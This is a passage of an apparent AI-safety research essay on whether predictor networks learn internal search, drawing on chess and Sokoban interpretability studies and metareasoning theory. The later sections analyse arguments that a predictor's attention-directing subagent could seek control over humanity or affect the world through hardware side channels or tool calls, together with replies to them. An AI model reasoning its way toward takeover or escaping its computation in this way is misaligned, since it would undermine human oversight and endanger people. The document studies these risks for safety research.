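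The network formed an induction head only when there were more than about 94 chains, and otherwise memorized them. By extrapolation, the researchers estimate that with up to about 7,000 chains, the network would eventually switch from the induction head to memorizing, and that with more, it could not store the chains well enough to switch.

Slowing the training of one part of the induction head about doubled the lower threshold, and telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it about tenfold. The slower training didn't change either method's final accuracy or complexity, so a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity can't fully explain the threshold. The circuit that becomes useful first can also dominate the predictions, leaving the other with little training signal.

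The same study is relevant to the worry that part of a search may bring no benefit without the rest. An induction head needs an early layer that records which symbol came before each position, and a later layer that uses those records to find matches. By a simple calculation, neither part helps without the other, so gradient descent should not start to form either. But Gibson and colleagues found that small correlations in the data reward each part slightly on its own. For example, a random chain is a little more likely than chance to return to the symbol it has just left. When they removed this correlation in a simplified transformer, the early layer's attention to the previous symbol grew more slowly at first.

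Gradient descent can assemble a procedure from parts that seem useless alone if each part slightly reduces the loss on the training data. It is unknown whether each part of an internal search would do this on hard inference problems.

### General methods without candidates

The general methods in these experiments all avoid search:

| Problem | Memorizing method or shortcut | General method |
|---|---|---|
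| Linear regression | Average the training tasks, weighted by fit | Solve eight linear equations |
| Balls from an urn | Average the training urns, weighted by fit | Count each type of ball, add one and rescale |
| Markov chains | Identify the training chain | Average what followed the current symbol before |
| Repeating a symbol | Copy the middle symbol | Find the earlier marker and copy the next symbol |

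Ridge regression covers infinitely many hypotheses without considering any of them individually. The memorizing methods come closer to considering separate candidates. In Gibson and colleagues' memorizing networks, an internal vector represented the posterior over the training chains. Replacing it with the vector from a different chain's sequence made the network predict with that other chain's probabilities. But such a network enumerates and weighs a stored list. For these problems, greater task variety replaced that enumeration with a method that neither lists nor scores candidates.

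The outcome might differ on problems that no short calculation can solve, such as large Sudoku grids, hard versions of the dinner puzzle, and the box with strongly interacting switches. The known general methods for finding exact solutions to these problems either try partial solutions and abandon those that fail, or use another procedure that takes comparably long. None of the four groups that varied their training tasks in this way used such a problem.

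Some problems that seem to require search can be solved without it. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) describes experiments on finding the length of the shortest path through a network and the lowest-weight set of links whose removal splits it. Both tasks can be stated as finding the best-scoring candidate, but standard algorithms solve them without examining every candidate. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that transformers could learn to find paths through a graph if the training distribution was right. Each point's representation held the set of points reachable from it, and successive layers merged these sets. This resembles the doubling procedure of looped transformers and rejects no candidates, so it isn't internal search in the sense used here. The transformers struggled on larger graphs,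 regardless of model size.

Sudoku is a better test. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on it, but the researchers explicitly taught the transformer trial and error and used a checker to validate its attempts. The result shows that a transformer can carry out a search procedure it is given, but not whether varied tasks would produce such a procedure.

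### Short programs and few steps

Hubinger and colleagues expected pressure for short descriptions to favour search and pressure for speed to discourage it. Recent theory suggests that the balance between these pressures depends on the network's design.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped networks whose weights have limited precision. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for some function. As K grows, the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute the function approaches

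K / log₂ K,

in units set by the precision. A program of a million bits would need a total of about 50,000 units. The number of loops doesn't appear in the formula, so a search that runs for a very long time costs no more than a fast program of equal length. For ordinary residual networks, which don't loop, Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, related a similar measure of weight to the size of the smallest logic circuit.

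Suppose scoring one candidate takes 500 gates. A looped network could reuse those gates to score 1,000 candidates with a little extra machinery, while a circuit without loops would need 500,000 gates. If a direct mapping took 100,000 gates, it would be larger than the looped search but smaller than the unlooped one. Pressure towards small weights could then favour search if the Predictor has loops, and the direct mapping if it doesn't.

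These theorems are about the smallest possible weights, and training may not find those weights. Musat also shows that drawing the weights of very large looped networks independently at random doesn't reproduce the preference for short programs. Almost all such networks either have large weights or never produce any output.

There is direct evidence that ordinary networks favour simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) varied the strength of this bias, trained networks on 64 of 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with a weaker bias did significantly worse when the target function was simple. In such experiments, a function counts as simple if it is easy to compress by some practical measure. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns against treating this bias as a universal preference for short programs, since every learning method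 makes restrictive assumptions. *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that any probability distribution over infinitely many programs must favour shorter ones in some sense, so claiming that networks have a simplicity bias is informative only if experiments measure it.

The bias also weakens as data accumulate. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor, which adopts a more complex rule only when it shortens the encoding of the data by more than the extra length of its own description. If a collection of heuristics took 5,000 more bits to describe than a search but encoded the data in 0.01 fewer bits per question, the compressor would favor the heuristics beyond 500,000 questions. With unlimited simulated data, the network should end up with whichever reachable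 method is most accurate within its computing limits, even if a search would be shorter. The compression argument is therefore strongest early in training or when data are scarce.

There is less evidence about speed. The two pressures are hard to separate in ordinary networks because, as *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) points out, larger networks hold longer programs and also do more computation. The path-merging transformers learned a method that needs few successive steps, but a slow step-by-step method might not have fit into their layers. The results so far are consistent with gradient descent favoring simple methods among those that fit, with an advantage for whichever becomes useful first. They don't show whether it also favors faster methods when slower ones would fit.

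### Raising variety where search is needed

The thirty-switch box would allow a close copy of Raventós and colleagues' experiment. Each task would be one setting of the switches, and the number of training settings would range from 64 to unlimited. The memorizing predictor would average over the training settings, and the general one over all 2³⁰ settings. A third reference predictor would repeatedly adjust thirty separate probabilities, because a network might generalize by this kind of refinement. The box whose switches each leave a separate trace would again be the comparison.

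If new settings became easy only in the box with separate traces, varied tasks would seem to produce a general method only where there is one that needs little computation. If networks also came close to the exact posterior for new settings of the interacting box, and did clearly better than refinement, search would be a serious candidate, and probes and interventions could then test for it.

If the rule connecting the switches to the lamp were fixed, a network could still learn heuristics that work only for that rule. A stricter version of the task would change the rule from dataset to dataset and include it in the input, so that heuristics for one rule would be of little use for the next. Running both versions with looped and ordinary networks, and with several strengths of weight decay, would test the effect of pressure towards short programs. Adding a small penalty for each loop would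 test the effect of pressure towards speed. If search appeared in looped networks and disappeared as the penalty rose, developers could use the penalty to discourage search during training.

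## Whether networks trained on the results of search learn to search

If developers train the Predictor on answers that the Explainer has helped to improve, the Predictor might learn to match them by searching internally. The best evidence comes from chess, where programs search explicitly, networks can learn from the results, and researchers can check which later moves affect a network's choice.

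### Strong chess without a search program

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected 10 million human games from the website Lichess. They then used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish made 15.3 billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each, which adds up to about 24 years of computing time.

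The researchers divided the chance of winning, from 0 to 100 percent, into 128 equal bins. They trained transformers to predict, from a position and a move, which bin Stockfish's estimate fell into. During play, ordinary code runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. The code lists only the first moves, so anything that depends on later moves has to come from the network.

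| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, with tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in training. But the transformer was weaker than Stockfish, the program it learned from. The gap of 412 rating points means that Stockfish should win about 91 percent of the points in a match between them.

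Some of the failures came from the inputs and labels. The network saw only the current position, so it couldn't tell when a move would repeat an earlier position and lead to a draw. The researchers had also labelled every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning, however long it took. In completely won positions, the network therefore sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, and the researchers had to add a check by Stockfish. A chess master who reviewed its games also found occasional tactical mistakes, the kind of error a search should prevent.

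Ruoss and colleagues didn't look inside the network, but they varied its depth. Small versions with the same number of parameters solved 79.5 percent of puzzles at eight layers, 81.3 percent at 16 and 79.5 percent at 32. If the network used additional layers to look further ahead, it should have kept improving with depth. However, the deeper versions also had narrower layers, so this is only weak evidence against a long internal search.

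### Later moves inside Leela's network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied one of its networks without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and gives a probability for every legal move. Its developers trained it on the results of tree searches guided by an earlier model. It stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can match information in the network to a square.

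In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's moves separately. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. The researchers tested this on 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and then on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They chose alterations that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker version. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the second run into the first. If the probability of the correct move fell, the network had been using information stored at that square.

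At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 13 percent. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would turn 50 percent into 37 percent.

The researchers also found an attention head in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking that link, one of 4,096 in the head, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. It had a much larger effect than blocking the other 4,095 links together. Other heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information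 out of the third move's square. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles.

Finally, a simple probe that was given the first move's square identified the third move's square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in a network with random weights. Together with the patching and blocking experiments, this is good evidence that a network trained on the results of search can learn to look ahead, even when it has no loops and answers in one pass.

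Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. They also selected difficult positions where look-ahead was likely, so their results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary games.

### Comparing lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to longer sequences. The fifth move often affected the choice of the first. The seventh had a weak effect and seemed to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

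Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The later moves of both lines therefore contribute to the choice, which is closer to search than looking ahead along a single line.

The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. The head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, and it also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. A different head was more active in longer lines without a checkmate. A general search procedure would not need to distinguish these cases, so the network may have learned several short look-ahead routines for common patterns. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated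 pattern matching.

These studies used an older network, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes Leela's later designs. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer one, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated its layers with large sets of simpler components called features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each position, they found the 100 features that most affected each of the two most probable moves.

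The two sets overlapped by 7 percent on average, so about 13 of each hundred features were shared. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67 percent, but those for the rival move by only 1.8 percent.

These results suggest that the network evaluates moves in parallel and compares them mainly at the end, when it converts their scores into probabilities. The rules determine the legal moves, and the network doesn't have to discard any before then. For first moves, this is closer to enumerating three coins than to searching, although the network could still search among the continuations of each move.

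One position shows the limits of these evaluations. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. A program that checked every move for an immediate checkmate would have found the right move. When Lin and colleagues switched off a feature that detected White's pawn on g2, which played no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6 percent.

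### Correct moves that the network discards

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that such failures are common in difficult puzzles. They worked out which move the older network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. By comparison, the final output was correct in 23,601 puzzles that met similar criteria.

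The network was still looking ahead in the puzzles it got wrong. Patching showed the same pattern as before, and the same head carried information back from the third move. But the last layers shifted towards safer play, while 87 percent of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so safer play was sometimes correct.

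The layer-by-layer results don't look like steady refinement either. The moves the network would have chosen after layers 5 and 10 gave ratings of 993 and 1,082, compared with 2,268 for its final choices. Until the last few layers, its ranking of the moves had almost nothing in common with its final ranking.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training target caused the failures. Training rewards the network for matching the share of visits that a tree search gives to each move. When they ran that search on the failed puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its visits on average, so the network had failed to match its target. The researchers think these positions almost certainly never appeared in training, so a habit that was useful in ordinary games carried over to positions where it was wrong.

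Together, the chess studies suggest that the networks combine short look-ahead with heuristics. The look-ahead affects the network's choice of move but does not always determine it. No study has found a general procedure that generates lines of play and rejects the bad ones.

### Plans that form and change in Sokoban

The evidence for rejected plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 8×8 puzzles with four boxes. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, runs three rounds of computation before each action, and keeps its internal state from one action to the next.

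The researchers used probes to decode, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, a longer route replaced an initial short one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

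The agent also acted on these routes. The researchers built 200 levels with a short path and a long path, and altered the agent's activations so that they represented the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer altered. Similar changes to the route of a box worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases. Random changes of the same size succeeded in at most 34 percent.

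*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a recurrent network plans in Sokoban. Certain activations represent the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square, and learned connections extend these routes one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form. The network thus generates a candidate route, rates it, and keeps or discards it based on the rating. This is closer to internal search than anything in the chess studies.

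Two features of these agents limit what we can infer from them about the Predictor. First, their reward depended on the results of their own actions, and one bad push could ruin everything that followed, so it helped to check a route before starting. A Predictor has no actions of its own to plan, although planning could still help it answer some questions, such as whether a conjecture has a proof. Second, the agents were recurrent. Unlike a fixed-depth network, they could use the same weights to extend a route many times and continue an unfinished plan after the next action.

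A network can learn look-ahead without recurrence or training on reward, since Leela's network did so from the recorded results of searches. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a standard non-recurrent design. But that agent learned from reward, and no experiment so far has separated the effects of reward and recurrence on whether a network learns to reject plans. The comparison would be closer if developers built the Predictor with recurrence.

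### When the problems exceed the network's capacity

Finding a path through a graph is simpler than playing chess, but the transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* struggled with larger graphs regardless of model size, even when they could use intermediate steps. The paper suggests that looped networks or gradually increasing the difficulty during training might help.

A later result suggests that training on very hard examples can prevent a network from learning a reliable method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the task of determining whether two points in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this exactly if the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between its points, is at most 3^L, so two layers can handle a diameter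 of up to 9.

The network learns the exact method when most of the training graphs are within its capacity. Graphs beyond its capacity push it towards a heuristic based on how many links each point has. Both the simplified transformer and a standard one learned the exact method when the researchers restricted the training data to graphs within capacity.

If the same holds for inference, developers who trained the Predictor on the Explainer's answers to the hardest questions might get heuristics instead of search. These heuristics could make the Predictor less reliable on easier questions that it had the capacity to answer exactly. Training only on answers that a single pass can reproduce would avoid this, but it would also make the Predictor more likely to learn a procedure, which, as with path merging, might not be a search.

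### Final answers and written traces

Leela's network and the transformers of Ruoss and colleagues learned from the final results of searches, which can be more or less detailed. When Ruoss and colleagues trained their smallest model only on Stockfish's best move, it solved 65.7 percent of puzzles, compared with 83.3 percent when they trained it on an estimate for every legal move. Most of the difference came from the number of training examples, because each position yields one best move but around thirty estimates.

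A written trace also records the steps of the search, including the candidates, their scores and which ones were rejected. In the earlier example of the box, a trace might list the weights of settings A and B (0.8 and 0.2), the probability that the lamp lights under each (0.9 and 0.1), and the resulting answer, 0.74. A network trained only on the final 0.74 could produce it in other ways, for example by giving A a weight of 0.9 and a lamp probability of 0.81. A network trained on the trace incurs a loss for each wrong intermediate number.

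Training on traces could therefore help with two problems. Learning each step of the procedure reduces the loss on its own, so gradient descent doesn't have to assemble a whole search before any part of it is useful. The trace can also specify the correct score, which makes the network less likely to learn a proxy instead. Because the search is written out, people can inspect it, and the network only has to learn to take the next step.

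The results of teaching such procedures are mixed. A Sudoku transformer that researchers explicitly taught to use trial and error was almost perfect, but writing intermediate steps did not overcome the difficulty transformers had with searching large graphs. A network could also write a plausible trace but base its answer on something else. If developers later trained it to give the same answers without writing the trace, the search could move into the network's weights, and the search's scores would no longer be visible.

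Reward can also teach a network to search step by step without example search traces. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a transformer that explores a branching tree. One attention head learns to suppress actions already tried, and another detects failures and makes the transformer backtrack. The method learned on shallow trees also worked on deep ones. When the goal was more often in some branches than in others and later rewards counted for less, training also favoured searching branches in a ranked order. The search consists of recorded actions, so it isn't evidence of search within a single forward pass.

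### From best moves to probabilities

The chess networks output probabilities, even though a player needs only the best move. This makes them more comparable to a Bayesian predictor, which has to give every plausible hypothesis the right weight. Ruoss and colleagues' network estimates how likely each possible Stockfish evaluation is, which is close to a posterior predictive for the result of a computation. Their study is therefore good evidence that a single pass can reproduce much of what a slow procedure finds, with some error. The same could be true of a Predictor trained on improved answers.

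Suppose an outside search gives slightly different answers each time, and the network learns to match them with a direct answer. As with the coin tosses, the average log loss is lowest when the network gives the average of the search's answers, so its random errors cancel out. In the bridge example, an average of ten draws was typically off by about 0.10, but a network trained on many such averages would still learn to answer 0.69. Systematic errors would not cancel. If the Explainer always omitted one possible cause of a closure, the network would learn to omit it too.

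Leela's targets are less suitable for this purpose. As a tree search continues, it gives a growing share of its visits to the move that looks best, so a move's share of visits is not the probability that it is best. If a similar search over the box's settings gave A 98 percent of its visits, a network trained on those shares would output a probability of 0.88 that the lamp lights, when the exact probability is 0.74. A search used to train a Bayesian predictor has to sample or weight hypotheses by their probability.

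The evidence of look-ahead applies best to questions about sequences of steps, such as proofs or the behaviour of a program. It is less informative about weighing explanations for a news report, where no rules list the options and there may be no single line of reasoning that settles the question. The discarded chess moves are relevant to both kinds of question. A Predictor could compute in one layer that an answer was dangerous and still report a low probability of harm, because later layers favoured what was usually true in training. This error could occur without a hidden objective, and reading the intermediate layers might reveal it.

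Leela's network could be used for an easy test in which the target is a probability. Its second output estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, and its developers train this output on how games actually ended. Researchers could repeat the patching experiments and measure the effect on this output instead of on the chosen move. Since the two outputs share the same layers, the second could be using look-ahead that the network learned for choosing moves. Training a new network only on the outcomes of games would settle this. If the squares of later moves still affected that network's estimates, learning to predict outcomes would have been enough to produce look-ahead.

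Researchers could then use the box with thirty interacting switches to test whether the result extends to posteriors. They could train three copies of one network, the first on simulated lamp results, the second on the averaged answers of an outside sampler, and the third on the sampler's written traces. They would test all three on datasets where setting A has a posterior probability of 0.8 and setting B has 0.2. For each dataset, they would make an altered version in which one changed button press rules out B. They would then patch activations from the network's run on the altered version into its run on the original.

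If a patch removed B from the network's calculation, its answers for every button should move to A's predictions. A button with a lamp probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B should go from 0.74 to 0.90, and one with 0.3 under A and 0.7 under B should go from 0.38 to 0.30. This result would show that the network weighs whole settings, and researchers could then use probes to look for rejected settings. If only the second copy weighed whole settings in a single pass, developers could reduce the risk of internal search by not training the Predictor on improved answers. If the first copy did so too, that precaution would not be enough, because ordinary training on outcomes would already produce search.

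## Whether choosing what to compute is a form of agency

A network that searches has limited computation, so something in it must determine which candidates and lines of reasoning it examines. According to the forum argument that the best predictor would be a consequentialist, this choice is a form of agency that could extend to actions in the world. How likely it is to extend that far depends on what the choice involves.

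### What a computation is worth

Metareasoning means deciding which computations are worth running. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 theory treats computations as actions. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the final decision if the reasoner runs that computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has positive value, the reasoner stops and acts.

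For a predictor, the decision is which probability to report. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), by Horvitz and colleagues, defines the value of computing by where the probabilities of relevant statements may move. The log loss turns such movements into a number. If p is the current probability, and a check c has possible results r that would change it to pᵣ, the value of running c and then stopping is

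V(c) = H(p) − Σ P(r) H(pᵣ) − cost(c).

Here P(r) is the chance of result r, and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the average log loss from reporting p when p is the correct probability.

Suppose a predictor gives a conjecture a probability of 0.5 and could test a special case of it. The test is equally likely to move the probability to 0.9 or 0.1, so it would reduce the average loss from 0.693 to 0.325, or by about 0.37 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). If each test adds a penalty of 0.30 nats, this one is worth running. Suppose the result is 0.9, and a second test would move the probability to 0.99 or 0.6. Since these must average 0.9, the chance of 0.99 is 10 in 13. The second test would reduce the average loss to 0.198, a gain of 0.13 nats, which is less than the penalty, so the predictor stops. If the penalty were 0.10 nats per test, it would run the second test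 too.

Looking one step ahead isn't always enough. Suppose a lamp lights exactly when two switches match, and each is equally likely to be up or down. Checking one switch leaves the probability of light at 0.5 whatever the result, so the immediate gain is zero, and a reasoner that considered only the next check would never start. But checking both switches reveals whether the lamp is lit, for a gain of 0.69, which exceeds the total penalty of 0.60 for the two checks.

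Hay and colleagues (2012) described choosing what to compute as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. Its states are the reasoner's beliefs, and its actions are computations. Each computation carries a penalty, and the benefit comes from the decision at the end. According to *Learning to select computations*, the computations in this model have no external effects. The model therefore assumes that thinking is separate from acting, which is the point in dispute.

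Choosing computations perfectly is usually infeasible. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) calls the problem intractable, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) that even simple versions are hard. The 2018 paper reports that Hay and others considered only the immediate gain from each computation and still outperformed planners without metareasoning. Horvitz and colleagues proposed doing some of the work in advance by analysing past problem-solving offline, and training a network can do something similar.

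### How much a trained network chooses

A fixed-depth network does the same amount of computation for every query. It doesn't choose when to stop, and skipping a check doesn't reduce the computation. TabPFN-3, for example, runs all its layers even when the predicted class stops changing early.

Such a network can still vary what its layers work on. Attention lets the input determine which information the network combines, as when TabPFN v2 bases a prediction on very few rows. Capacity is limited, so working on one candidate leaves less for others.

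A network can select useful computations without estimating the value of any of them. Estimating that value would also use up layers, and might take as much work as the computation itself. Training can instead build in habits, such as attending to a certain part of the input for a certain kind of question. The look-ahead in Leela's chess network may partly work this way, since different attention heads matter in different types of position. Gradient descent would then have done the metareasoning in advance, by strengthening the computations that lowered the average loss.

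A looped network would have more use for an estimate of its remaining error if it could decide when to stop. Such an estimate would be even more useful to a component that selects tool calls, such as searches or programs to run.

| | Fixed-depth network | Looped network that decides when to stop | Component that selects tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | What to combine | What to combine and whether to continue | Which sources or programs to use |
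| Criterion applied to each query | Possibly none | Probably an estimate of remaining error | Expected gain in accuracy |
| Foresight | Possibly none | Probably at least one step | Likely results of each call |
| Outside effects before the answer | None intended | None intended | Possible with every call |

Bengio and colleagues describe a behavioural sign of intention: a system reliably produces an outcome that it would almost never reach without aiming for it. A network that regularly found the few plausible settings of the box with sixty switches would show this sign. But it would be aiming at an accurate answer to one query. It would need no preference about the world, and without tools it would have no intended way to affect the world before answering. Whether to call this agency is partly a matter of definition, but the safety question is whether the network could also aim at outcomes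 outside the computation.

### The attention-director argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, is the source of an argument that it would. Cohen and Hutter attribute it to his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness* and restate it in five steps, for a network that imitates people:

1. Learning to imitate people means learning to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and which thoughts to think.
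3. These decisions must serve a goal, which is to reach an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and then direct all available resources toward the goal.
5. The part of the network that directs attention will recognize this possibility and act on it.

The first three steps describe metareasoning, although a network that relied on habits would not need a goal at query time. Cohen and Hutter reject the last two steps. They point out that control over humanity is mainly useful for long-term goals, while answering the current query accurately is a short-term goal. They call the part that directs attention the subagent. Their main reply, like their first objection to deceptive alignment, concerns what the subagent would believe about its own choices.

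### A model of the computation or a model of the world

To choose between computations, the subagent must have beliefs about what each would lead to. Cohen and Hutter compare two models it could use. Model N covers only the computation. It estimates how accurate the network's prediction will be if the subagent directs attention one way or another, and leaves out everything that happens after the computation ends. In Model M, the subagent's choices control a computer on Earth and can affect the outside world through it.

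Computers normally keep a running computation separate from its surroundings until it produces an output, so the subagent has never seen its choices change anything outside before the computation ended. Model N and Model M both account for all its experience, but Model M also includes effects the subagent has never observed. If Model N is much simpler, the subagent is unlikely to take Model M seriously. It would then not see its choices as affecting the outside world, and would have no reason to attempt a takeover.

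Cohen and Hutter consider an objection to the claim that Model M is more complex. To predict people, the network needs a good model of Earth, and Earth contains the computer running the network, so the model would seem to include the effects of the subagent's choices already. They give two answers. First, a description of Earth includes only what the subagent actually does, but choosing requires knowing what would happen if it did something else. To find out, the subagent would have to alter the state of one particular computer in its model of Earth and work out the results. Second, the laws inside a model never determine how outside inputs enter it, so connecting choices to the model always takes extra description.

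### Testing the reply

The reply depends on both simplicity and the short-term goal to rule out Model M. Suppose Model M takes 30 more bits to describe than Model N. Its initial probability is then about a billionth of Model N's, and past experience can't change that ratio because the models agree about the past. Such a small probability could still matter if the possible gain were large. On one yes-or-no question with an expected loss of 0.69, taking over the world could reduce the loss by at most 0.69, and a billionth of that is negligible. But a subagent that cared about ten billion future questions could expect to gain more than 6 from the same gamble.

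The computation is not perfectly separated from the outside world. Cohen and Hutter accept that some unusual computations might disturb the hardware and so affect the world through a side channel. But a subagent that had never seen such an effect would have no reason to seek one, so the first would have to happen by accident. That is unlikely, because engineers design computers to be robust in normal use.

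Forecasts raise a harder problem. Cohen and Hutter say that nothing after the prediction matters to the subagent's goal. That is true if the goal is to match an existing record, which is how training on fixed data scores every answer, but not if the goal is for the forecast to come true, as in the bank run example. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, but matching the record never requires Model M.

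The Scientist AI design weakens the argument from complexity in another way. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to learn how its own released answers would affect events. They suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions influence outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. The Predictor must therefore represent a released answer, change it hypothetically and work out the consequences. An imitator might never learn to do this, and this ability accounts for much of Model M's complexity. The remaining complexity comes from connecting a choice inside the computation to the answer that the system eventually releases, and that connection might add only a few bits.

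Making Model M useless in training is then a better protection than relying on simplicity. Bengio and colleagues don't allow any training signal to pass from a released answer back into the Predictor. Like consequence-invariant training in general, this removes the reward for using Model M but doesn't prove that the network would never use it. Using Model M would also take extra computation, which could make the Predictor less accurate.

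### The rational-subroutine argument

Another argument starts from the people a network predicts. Cohen and Hutter attribute it to a 2023 social media post by Yudkowsky and restate it in two steps:

1. If an imitator can simulate people doing means-end reasoning, which works out how to reach a goal, then it contains the ability to do such reasoning.
2. The subroutine that does this reasoning will probably discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and so it will do that.

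The post, as quoted in their reference list, makes only the first claim, which resembles Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that a system able to reason about people could reuse the same machinery for its own optimizing.

Cohen and Hutter answer, as they did to Krueger, that predicting people requires planning of human quality, not optimal planning. They also argue that a subroutine for means-end reasoning needs a goal, a list of available actions, and an account of how those actions affect the world, from which it returns a plan. In their example, the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. The subroutine can work out the right keystrokes, but something else must execute them before any email is sent.

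The argument has one exception. A subroutine's output is a set of values in a computer's memory. If the subroutine's available actions were to write values into those same memory locations, finishing the plan would also carry it out. But simulating a person doesn't require inputs that define the actions this way, so the argument gives no reason to expect the network to supply them.

The two arguments are stronger together. A network that already had a planner for simulating people might reuse it to direct its own attention, with accuracy as the goal and computations as the actions. If the planner used Model N to predict the effects of those computations, this would just be good metareasoning. But the planner could also work with models of Earth, since people's plans are about Earth, so switching to Model M would take less new machinery than starting from nothing. Training would still have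 to favour the switch, or at least not remove it, and the switch has no advantage when the data are fixed.

### When thinking includes tool calls

The reply's central premise is false for a network with tools, because if the network can run a web search or send a message partway through its computation, its choices have visible effects outside the network before it answers. Model N can't predict what a search will return, so the network needs a larger model than N.

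That model need not be Model M. For an archive that never changes or a program that runs in isolation, the network could learn what kind of result each request returns and treat the request as another computation. A message to a person is different because the reply may depend on what the message caused the person to do. The more a tool can change, the more accuracy a network could gain from modelling the world around it.

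In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that a competitive AI system has to gather information and run experiments, which looks inherently agentic. They would let the scaffold manage these activities. The system may use a tool only to reduce approximation error on the current query, and the Predictor may use the result only as information to condition on. New documents must first go through contextualization. If a learned component selects the tool calls, its developers should define success as improving the training objective, not as achieving an effect in the world.

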